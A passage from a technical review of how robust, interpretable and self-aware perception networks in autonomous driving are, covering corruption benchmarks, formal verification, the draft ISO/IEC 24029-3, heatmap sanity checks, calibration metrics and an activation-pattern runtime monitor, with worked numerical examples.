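*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to lidar and to detectors that combine lidar and camera data. It covers 27 disturbances, including unusually shaped objects and misaligned sensors. Its relative corruption error is the share of performance lost, or 1 minus the rPC.

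In a test of 24 detectors, the ones that scored better on undisturbed data generally coped better with disturbance, and detectors that combined camera and lidar coped better than those that used only one. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to disturbed images. The most damaging group of disturbances came from motion, not weather. For example, a lidar scans while the vehicle moves, so software shifts the measured points to compensate, and a small error in the assumed movement distorts the whole scene.

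### Camera, lidar and merged sensors in 2026

Song, Liu and colleagues published results on the same benchmark in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026). The table shows mean average precision in per cent on disturbed nuScenes data, averaged over the five levels of severity. RoboDistill is their own detector, which builds on the earlier RoboFusion.

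| Disturbance | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboFusion (both) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Part of the lidar's view missing | – | 20.8 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| Errors in motion compensation | – | 11.0 | 41.9 | 48.3 |

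Snow reduces the camera detector's performance by 86% and RoboDistill's by only 2%. This difference may not come only from using both sensors, because Song and colleagues pretrained RoboDistill's image-processing part on pictures with the benchmark's own disturbances. Michaelis and colleagues had ruled this out for their benchmark, which was meant to test networks on disturbances absent from their training.

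Pretraining on the kind of disturbance used in the test can have a large effect on the score. On the benchmark's version of the KITTI dataset, Song and colleagues compared their pretrained image model with the general-purpose model they had started from. In artificial rain, their model scored 86.8% for cars and the general-purpose model 56.8%. Some of this difference may come from the ordinary driving pictures in the pretraining. Even so, the 86.8% is mainly evidence of performance in a kind of rain that the network had been pretrained on. Song and colleagues still describe the disturbances as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

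Detectors that merge camera and lidar data also depend heavily on the lidar. In 2022, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* reported that the fusion detectors of the time failed when the lidar malfunctioned. RoboDistill does better than CenterPoint when part of the lidar's view is missing, but it still loses a third of its performance. A manufacturer that counts on the camera as a backup would need to test the loss of lidar data separately, because it has little weight in an average over 27 disturbances.

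Testing with both sensors disturbed at once is even more important for designs that multiply failure probabilities. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticizes existing methods for disturbing only the camera or only the lidar, although severe weather can affect both. Dong and colleagues are an exception, because their artificial weather affects both sensors. But assessing a two-channel design requires knowing how often both channels would miss the same pedestrian, and a benchmark score for a merged detector does not show this.

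### Artificial and real weather

Michaelis and colleagues also tested whether gains on artificial disturbances carry over to real weather. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained networks only on clear or daytime images, again with three kinds of training data, and tested them in other conditions. The table shows average precision in per cent.

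| Test images | Original training images | Repainted images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, undisturbed | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 artificial disturbances | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, dense artificial fog | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both ordinary and repainted images gives the best result in every disturbed or unfamiliar condition, but the improvement over ordinary training is 41% on the artificial disturbances and only 1% in real rain, 3% in real snow and 5% at night. The network trained only on repainted images does 20% better than the ordinary one on the artificial disturbances but more than 20% worse in all three real conditions, so a developer who used the benchmark to choose between those two would have picked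 the wrong one for those conditions. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts performance under natural disturbances, but these results support only a weaker claim.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The real weather was mild, and many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. Training on clear-weather images gave scores of 27.8% on clear images and 27.6% on rainy ones, so there was little gap to close. The artificial and real results also come from different datasets.

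Dong and colleagues report that performance in their artificial weather is consistent with performance on real data, but they accept that some gap between the two is inevitable. They say the gap is hard to measure because most datasets with real bad weather are small and come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so a lower score might be due to the weather or to any of these other differences.

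A fog chamber avoids part of this problem because engineers can control the fog. If they record the same scene with and without fog, any difference in the score must come from the fog. However, a chamber is too small to place a pedestrian 150 metres away. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes a dataset of about 12,000 samples recorded in real weather and a further 1,500 from a fog chamber.

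The severity levels in corruption benchmarks also make it hard to apply results to the road. Song and colleagues point out that these levels, from 1 to 5, do not correspond to physical quantities such as snowfall or visibility. A manufacturer that allows its system to drive in fog with a visibility of at least 150 metres cannot tell whether this means level 2 or level 4.

The artificial fog in the Cityscapes test does have a physical scale, because its density β determines how quickly contrast fades with distance. Visibility is roughly 3/β, so the test's three densities, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, correspond to about 600, 300 and 150 metres. At those visibilities, the detector with ordinary training kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its performance. Developers could compare these figures with a stated limit on visibility, but they would still need to check them in real fog.

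Artificial weather can also leave out the most important effect of real weather. Simulated sunlight does not reduce BEVFormer's performance in the 2026 results, but a low sun can wash out much of a real camera image, so this result is not evidence that the detector works in glare. Similarly, artificial snow usually consists of flakes drawn over the scene, whereas real snow can also stick to the lens.

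Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, show how much a blocked lens matters, using K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings from real bad weather. The camera's view is clear in 21 of the 58 sequences and partly hidden by snow, rain or fog in 28. In the other 9, the camera shows no objects at all. No training method can make a network find a car in the camera images from those nine sequences, so robustness has to come from another sensor.

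Park and colleagues added a camera to two existing detectors that merge lidar and radar. The camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made the results worse. One would expect the opposite from the artificial benchmark, where adding a sensor seems to improve results with almost no downside. They then estimated which parts of the image were reliable and suppressed the rest, which improved on the detectors without a camera by up to 7.4 percentage points.

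### What a proof of robustness covers

Tests on disturbed images cannot rule out that some untested disturbance would make an object disappear. Formal verification can, for a given image and a given bound on the change. It usually works like this:

1. Engineers choose an image, a bound (for example, that no pixel may change by more than two brightness levels) and a property, such as "the network still reports a stop sign".
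2. A program calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take under any permitted change, layer by layer.
3. If even the lowest possible score for the stop sign is high enough, the proof is complete.
4. If not, the program picks a neuron that could be either on or off, treats the two cases separately, and repeats the calculation. It stops when it has proved every case, found a change that violates the property, or run out of time.

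A toy network with two pixels shows why the fourth step is necessary. The pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. Neuron A subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.5. Neuron B adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives 0.1. The network's score is A − B = 0.4, and it reports a sign if the score is above 0.1.

No permitted change can hide the sign, because the score always stays above 0.1. If B is off, the score is at least 0.4. If B is on, the first pixel cancels out and the score is 1 minus twice the second pixel, which is at least 0.2. Bounding A and B separately gives a minimum that is too low. Under the permitted changes, A lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and B between 0 and 0.3, so that minimum is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The score cannot reach 0 because A is lowest when the first pixel is dark, while B is highest when it is bright.

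Every such split can double the number of cases, which is why the search on the small motorway network ran out of time in 2017. Tools have improved greatly since then. Recent tasks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, include image classifiers with a few million parameters, but the images are only about 32 to 64 pixels wide and the permitted change is often a single brightness level. Object detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because the proof must also show that a box in roughly the right place remains after the clean-up step.

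Proofs that cover brightness changes of only one or two levels do not cover the far larger changes caused by weather. In the standard formula for artificial fog, the share of an object's own light that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where β measures the fog's density and d is the distance. With a visibility of 150 metres and a pedestrian 50 metres away, this share is 37%, and the rest of the brightness comes from the fog. If the pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the fog 200, the coat's brightness in the image is about 141, a change of 101 levels.

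Engineers can instead bound the fog density and try to prove that the network finds the pedestrian at every density up to 0.02 per metre. Only one number then varies instead of hundreds of thousands, and the proof covers a disturbance that drivers meet. But it holds only for fog that follows the formula, and real fog can be patchy or glow in the headlights. In either form, the proof applies to a single image, so even a thousand such proofs do not guarantee that the network will find the pedestrian in a new image.

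### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO and its partner organisation IEC have split the assessment of robustness across several documents. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods and, as of 8 December 2025, was a draft at the DIS stage, when ISO circulates a text for comments before it can become an International Standard (ISO, 2025). Part 3 applies to neural networks in general, not only to those in vehicles.

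The draft describes three measures that can lead to a pass or a fail:

- The performance drop is the difference between the scores in normal and in disturbed conditions.
- The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the network responds wrongly to a known disturbance. Developers can sometimes measure it without ground truth, by checking whether the output changes when it should stay the same.
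- The violation probability is the estimated chance that a random disturbance makes the network break a stated requirement.

For each measure, developers must set a threshold before the test and justify it. This is the draft's most useful addition to the 2018 metrics, which had no thresholds. Developers must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances and collect new data regularly once the network is in use. The draft also recommends checking the network again after moving it to different hardware, because a chip in a vehicle may calculate with less precision than the computer used to train the network.

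The draft does not suggest any values for the thresholds, and its rule for the performance drop can favour the weaker network. In the BDD100K test, the ordinary network's score fell from 27.8% to 23.6% in real snow, a drop of 4.2 percentage points. The score of the network trained only on repainted images fell by 2.2 points, from 20.9% to 18.7%. With a threshold of 3 points, only the second network counts as robust, although the first scores higher in snow. The rule therefore also needs a minimum score.

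The violation probability measures how often random disturbances cause a failure, which is hard to establish with ordinary tests or proofs when failures are rare. Suppose one random noise pattern in a million makes a network miss a stop sign. A formal search may show that such a pattern exists but not how rare it is, and ordinary sampling would take millions of trials. The draft refers to a method called multi-level splitting. In a simplified version, engineers draw 1,000 random patterns and keep the 100 that lower the network's confidence most. They then create 1,000 variations of these that are at least as harmful, keep the worst 100, and repeat the process. If a tenth of the patterns in the sixth round hide the sign, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after roughly 6,000 trials.

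These statistical methods give no guarantee, as ISO acknowledges, but they can explore a much wider range of inputs than a proof can. Their estimates depend on the assumed noise distribution. If real sensor noise has a different pattern, an estimate of one in a million may be badly wrong even though the calculation was correct.

### Manipulated signs and poor visibility on production vehicles

Deliberately fooling a perception network is often harder on the road than on a test image. In 2025, researchers led by a team at the University of California, Irvine, reported testing published attacks on the sign recognition of several production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but most did not carry over to other cars, and overall the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier research had suggested.

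The researchers found that a likely reason is that production systems tend to keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a manipulated stop sign escapes detection in 90% of frames. If one detection is enough and the frames are independent, the chance of escaping in all 60 frames of an approach is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 90%. Memory can also make a fake sign more effective, since one false detection can persist. The attack success rate per image can therefore overstate or understate the risk to the vehicle.

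The case for testing poor visibility is more direct, because crashes have already happened. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect.

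The agency asked, among other things, whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. A corruption benchmark cannot test this. Its score shows how many objects a detector still finds in fog, but safety also depends on whether the vehicle slows down or hands over to the driver in time. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a handover to a human counts as a way to achieve robustness. Developers then have to measure how reliably and how early the system recognises the disturbance, as well as how well it detects objects.

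## Interpretability: can it be measured, and does it make perception safer?

A network can find pedestrians in both sunshine and fog and still depend on something other than the pedestrian. If nearly everyone in the training images is standing on a zebra crossing, the network may learn to detect the stripes. It will score well on test images from similar streets but miss people who cross elsewhere.

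Some researchers conclude that developers must check what a detection depends on. Cheng and colleagues, who take this position, designed one of their eight metrics to expose networks that identify objects by their surroundings. Other researchers argue that only behaviour matters, because the network's output determines whether a vehicle brakes, and a convincing explanation of that output may be wrong. They think developers should just test the network on people who are not on a crossing.

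The first group is right about the danger, because researchers have found networks that rely on the wrong features. But they found one of the clearest cases by changing images and observing the output, which is the second group's method. There is little evidence that visual explanations of a network's decisions help engineers find faults.

### How to make an occlusion heatmap

The two metrics that Cheng and colleagues propose both start from an occlusion heatmap, which shows where covering a small part of the image lowers the network's confidence. For one pedestrian, the steps are:

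1. Run the network on the original image and note its confidence, for example 0.90.
2. Cover a small square of the image with a patch, such as plain grey, and run the network again.
3. Look at the boxes that still overlap the true box well enough, and record the highest confidence for "pedestrian" at the patch's position.
4. Move the patch and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
5. Mark a position as sensitive if the recorded confidence is below a chosen threshold.

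This method works for any detector because it uses only the outputs, but it is slow. Moving the patch 16 pixels at a time across an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels requires running the detector about 8,000 times. The metrics also require the exact outline of each object, which many datasets lack.

### Two scores from one heatmap

In the example from the 2018 paper, a pedestrian's heatmap has nine sensitive positions. The patch touches the pedestrian at 30 positions, and five of these are sensitive, all of them around the head.

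Interpretation precision is the share of sensitive positions that lie on the object: 5/9, or 56%.

Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object's positions that are sensitive: 5/30, or 17%.

These are the formulas for precision and recall, applied to patch positions instead of boxes, but here a developer wants a high first score and a low second score.

The other four sensitive positions are in the background, so covering something beside the pedestrian is enough to lower the network's confidence that he is there. Cheng and colleagues show a real photograph of a person in front of a red car. The sensitive positions for the car are mostly on the car, but many of those for the person are not on the person.

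Signposts and parked cars often hide part of a pedestrian, so occlusion sensitivity is useful even to someone who doubts all explanations. But the score covers only small patches, so a score of 17% does not show whether the network can detect a pedestrian whose whole lower body is behind a car. If the same part of an object is sensitive in many images, Cheng and colleagues advise testing whether the network still detects the object with that part hidden.

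### How the settings change the scores

Both scores depend on the threshold. Suppose the nine sensitive positions come from a threshold of 0.5. With the same network and image, other thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Sensitive positions | On the pedestrian | Interpretation precision | Occlusion sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 17% |
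| 0.7 | 24 | 10 | 42% | 33% |

A developer could therefore improve both scores by lowering the threshold. A fixed threshold also favours confident networks. With a threshold of 0.5, a position counts as sensitive for a pedestrian detected with confidence 0.55 if the confidence drops by more than 0.05, but for a pedestrian detected with confidence 0.95 only if it drops by more than 0.45. Measuring the drop as a share of the original confidence would reduce this problem.

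Patch size matters because a position counts as "on the object" if the patch touches any part of it. A patch 50 pixels wide can be centred almost 25 pixels to the side of a pedestrian and still count. If the network depends on a traffic light right beside the pedestrian, a large patch can make it seem to depend on the pedestrian instead.

Interpretation precision for several objects also depends on the choice between averaging the objects' scores and pooling their sensitive positions. Suppose one object has a single sensitive position, which lies on the object, and another has 100, of which ten lie on the object. Averaging the two scores gives 55%, while pooling all 101 positions gives 11%.

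A more serious problem is that a detector can get nearly perfect scores because it has very few sensitive positions. If the only one is on the pedestrian's head, interpretation precision is 100% and occlusion sensitivity is 3%. The network could be excellent, or it could be recognising the pedestrian from the zebra crossing, the traffic light and the body together, so that covering a small part of any of them makes little difference. In the second case, it might also report a pedestrian on an empty crossing. With no sensitive positions at all, occlusion sensitivity is a perfect 0% and interpretation precision is undefined (0/0).

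Low interpretation precision is not always a fault. A distant cyclist may be only a few pixels tall, and the surrounding road helps identify the cyclist. People also use surroundings to recognise objects in blurred images. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but a fixed pass mark would penalise some networks that use context sensibly.

### Removing whole objects

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested dependence on surroundings more directly. They cut whole objects out of photographs, used a second network to fill the gaps with plausible background, and compared the outputs before and after.

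The rule for image classifiers was that a photograph should score lower for "keyboard" with the keyboard removed than with something else removed. The classifiers broke rules of this kind in 34% of cases. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed but 1.99 with the monitors removed. The classifier for computer mice failed this test more than 90% of the time, although its average precision was 0.88.

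They also tested a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed how well the network marked the road in 21% of images and the pavement in 22%. The network was apparently using cars to tell the two apart. The table shows its IoU on unedited photographs, before and after training on images with objects removed.

| | Road, cars present | Road, no cars | Pavement, cars present | Pavement, no cars |
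|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original network's IoU for pavement was 0.59 over all the photographs but only 0.40 on streets without cars, a drop that the overall figure does not show. Photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons, but the edited images make it likely that the missing cars are part of the cause. Retraining closed only a small part of the gap.

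Shetty and colleagues write that this dependence could be catastrophic in a self-driving car, but they did not test a network from a vehicle, and their training images came from a general collection of scenes. They also distinguish harmful from harmless dependence, which still takes human judgement. When they removed a plant, the network often relabelled its pot as a rubbish bin, which they consider reasonable because an empty pot looks like one.

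### Do heatmaps reflect the network?

Many heatmap methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much each pixel affects the output. They are much faster than occlusion, but their heatmaps can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

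Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a variant of Grad-CAM that uses it failed because their heatmaps barely changed when the weights were randomised. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the network. Some other methods multiply their result by the pixel values, so a bird in the photograph stayed recognisable in the heatmap even after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging heatmaps by eye can mislead.

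Later work made the conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which images contained several objects but only one determined the label. The paper also notes that the correct heatmap is unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two original checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

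In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the random-weights test to four heatmap methods on three detectors. They judged 15 images by eye and gave points for signs that the heatmap had changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two methods based on guided backpropagation scored 1 and the other two scored 5. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method, so a developer who changes the detector should repeat the test. Their overall verdict is unclear, because they write that all the methods pass but also that Faster R-CNN fails.

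An occlusion heatmap should pass the random-weights test almost automatically, because it records the network's own outputs. Its weakness is that the patch covering part of the image can itself affect those outputs. A grey square over a street is unlike anything in the training images, so confidence may drop because of the square rather than because of what it hides.

Deletion and insertion tests are the usual ways to check whether a heatmap is faithful to the network. A deletion test removes the hottest parts of the image first and measures how quickly confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the hottest parts first. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes a version for detectors that follows the score of a single target box, because a street scene may contain several cars. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans,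 warns that the results depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test follows confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

### One detector, six heatmaps

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) compares six heatmap methods on several detectors. The table shows results for one detector, Deformable-DETR, on street scenes from Cityscapes. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The paper's own method, also called EIVE, uses the weights with which the detector combines information from different parts of the image.

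| Method | Share of heat on the object | Hottest point on the object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1% | 2% | 0.006 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2% | 3% | 0.008 | 0.217 |
| ODAM | 13% | 65% | 0.139 | 0.153 |
| D-RISE | 1% | 46% | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| VPS | 5% | 10% | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| EIVE | 86% | nearly 100% | 0.235 | 0.156 |

The detector is the same in every row, but the share of heat on the object ranges from 1% to 86%. Interpretation precision is a slightly different measure, because it counts positions beyond a threshold instead of adding up heat. But readers can learn very little about a manufacturer's network from a score of this kind if the manufacturer doesn't name the heatmap method.

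D-RISE, the method in the table most similar to the occlusion heatmap, covers random parts of the image thousands of times. It puts only 1% of its heat on the object, yet it has the best deletion score. One likely reason is that road users are small. A pedestrian of 40 × 100 pixels fills 0.2% of a Cityscapes image, so faint heat over the whole background can outweigh strong heat on the person. Another possibility is that the detector uses the background. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) gives this explanation for why its own method ranked second by share of heat on the object in a test on rare classes that the detector had not fully learned.

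EIVE's 86% is also less informative than it looks. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) observes that a detector's heatmap typically resembles the box it has predicted. An engineer who already has the box learns little from such a heatmap. Xiang and colleagues also train detectors to concentrate these weights on the object and report that detection improves. After such training, hot spots on the object are weaker evidence, because the detector was trained to produce them.

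Xiang and colleagues explained only correct detections, with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. The metrics from 2018 also start from a detected object, so they provide no score for a pedestrian the network missed.

### Do engineers find more faults with heatmaps?

Good evidence for heatmaps would be a case where a heatmap exposed a defect in a driving network with good test scores, and engineers then confirmed the defect. The segmentation network that relied on cars does not qualify, because Shetty and colleagues found the problem without heatmaps.

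Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with the car supplier IEE to develop HUDD, a tool in which heatmaps play a larger part (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*). HUDD collects the test images that a network got wrong and calculates heatmaps for the network's internal layers. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that their errors share a cause. An engineer looks at a few images from each group to identify the cause.

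HUDD sorted a traffic-sign network's 2,317 errors into 20 groups, so inspecting five images from each group means looking at 100 images, or 4% of the total. For four networks that observe the driver's face or eyes, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, so they knew details such as the angle of the head. In 57% to 100% of the groups, depending on the network, at least one such detail varied no more than half as much as it did among all errors. This test is lenient, especially for the network with 54 details, any one of which could satisfy it. Retraining with images similar to those in the groups improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and worked better than the alternatives the team tried.

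*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) reports that HUDD has helped identify gaps in training data and incomplete definitions of classes. However, HUDD explains only errors that the test set has already exposed, so it cannot discover failures that the tests missed. The saving in effort is also an estimate, and Fahmy and colleagues left a study with engineers for later.

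In experiments, heatmaps have helped people understand networks only modestly. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted a classifier's output better with heatmaps than without them, but were still right only 60.7% of the time. Heatmaps for objects that the classifier had missed were of negligible use, which suggests that they would be little help in investigating why a network missed a pedestrian.

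*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participants with a program trained to detect labelling errors in a set of dog photographs. The program was right more than 95% of the time when given the classifier's prediction, but 50% to 65% of the time when given a heatmap. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports that, in some settings, a network's heatmaps for an unfamiliar kind of image look much like those of a network trained on that kind, so an engineer who relies on appearance could miss the problem.

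Tools that search for failures directly have somewhat better evidence. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes a tool that uses earlier failures to suggest what to test next. In rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, people found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that did not adapt. The tasks included object detection, but the study did not compare the tool with heatmaps. Evidence for debugging tools can also be much weaker. *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for groups of similar errors, asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred. This small survey does not show which tool finds more faults.

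None of these experiments shows how much a heatmap would help an engineer who works on pedestrian detection every day. Such an engineer might notice things that a layperson or a program would not. A fair trial would give two groups of engineers the same network with known defects, and give heatmaps to only one group.

### Debugging, incident analysis and safety arguments

Pavlitska and colleagues do not consider poor interpretability directly hazardous, but they derive a safety goal from it that engineers must be able to monitor and trace perception failures. They also recommend logging and explanation methods to counter attackers who cause untraceable errors. These measures do not prevent the first failure but could help prevent the next.

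Engineers can use the results of debugging in the hazard analysis that the automotive standards require. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) treats each of HUDD's groups as a situation in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers can then estimate how often the situation arises, how dangerous it is and what to do about it. This is more useful than a single interpretability score for the whole network.

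After a crash, engineers have time to run the network thousands of times on one image. In the earlier example of the man pushing a bicycle, they could recover his deleted box from the recorded image, replace the bicycle with plain road and run the network again. If the confidence score for the man rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the bicycle was probably part of the cause. They would have to repeat the test on other images, because the editing itself can affect the result.

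Interpretability can support other evidence in a safety argument. In their diagram for nn-dependability-kit, Cheng and colleagues give it a separate goal beside the success rate. It is hard to derive a minimum interpretation precision from a limit on crashes. But if a heatmap suggests that a network needs parked cars to recognise the pavement, developers can set a requirement for its performance on streets without cars and test it. The test result belongs in the safety argument whether or not the heatmap correctly identified the reason.

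## Confidence and unfamiliar inputs: does the network know when it may be wrong?

Engineers reviewing a crash recording can see that the network missed a pedestrian, but the vehicle has no such reference while it drives. The vehicle can slow down, hand over to the driver or rely more on another sensor only if something indicates that its perception has become unreliable.

None of the four RICC attributes covers whether a network can indicate that its output may be wrong, so many researchers want a fifth, usually called confidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes confidence in its camera example. Cheng and colleagues also went beyond their four attributes when they gave nn-dependability-kit a warning for use on the road.

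A perception system clearly needs a warning when its network may be wrong, but the available measures are weak. Confidence scores describe only the objects a network reports, so they don't cover objects it misses. In a 2026 test on driving data, a monitor that caught 80% of the frames with a missed object also raised an alarm on half of the other frames.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the boxes into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes, and weight each gap by the number of boxes:

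ECE = Σ (boxes in the bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes.

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, so the confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

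A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence values are not useful. Of these 1,000 boxes, 710 are correct. If the network gave every box a confidence of 0.71, the ECE would be zero, but the confidence would not help distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones. A developer could also cut the ECE from 0.07 to 0.007 by keeping another 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, if 1% of those were correct. Two ECE scores are therefore comparable only if both tests discard boxes below the same confidence cut-off.

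### Missed objects have no confidence

Researchers have adapted ECE to object detection in several ways. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also accounts for box position and size, because a detector may be well calibrated in the middle of the image and overconfident at the edges. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes another version that includes how well the boxes fit. If 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct and their average IoU is 0.7, their confidence should be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

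These versions still evaluate only the boxes the detector outputs. A pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score, so the miss does not affect the result. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) calls a definition limited to returned detections "weaker (and therefore incomplete)".

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) show the gap clearly in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows results for three of them.

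| Detector | Mean average precision, clear day | Loss at night | ECE, clear day | ECE at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 58% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

YOLOv8n's detection score fell by more than half at night, yet its ECE improved slightly. The model detected only 25% of the people, compared with 45% on clear days, but the boxes it drew around people were correct about as often as before (73% and 69%). Mahin and colleagues take the low ECE as a sign of reliable confidence. That is fair for the reported boxes, but those boxes would not alert a planner to the three out of four people the model missed. The day and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not explain the whole loss.

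Developers can correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores, but this normally requires labelled images from the conditions in which the network will work, and it does not improve detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with artificial fog in which rescaling cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog continued to harm detection.

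### The activation pattern monitor

A monitor can look for signs of trouble inside the network instead of relying on its stated confidence. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed one that uses the same on-off states as neuron k-activation but judges a single image instead of a whole test set. It works as follows:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and record which neurons in a layer near the output are on and which are off.
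2. For each class, they store the patterns from all the images that the network classified correctly.
3. They add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, then 101, 011 and 000 also count as familiar.
4. They choose γ using labelled validation images. If it is too small, the monitor warns about harmless images, and if it is too large, it hardly ever warns.
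5. On the road, the monitor looks up the current pattern among those for the class that the network has chosen. If the pattern is not there, it raises a warning.

The storage format can handle about 200 neurons, so for larger layers engineers monitor only those that most influence the decision. Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built it only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The last column of the table follows from their figures and the digit network's error rate of 1.19%.

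| Test | γ | Images with a warning | Warnings on which the network was wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | – |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | – |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | – |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – |

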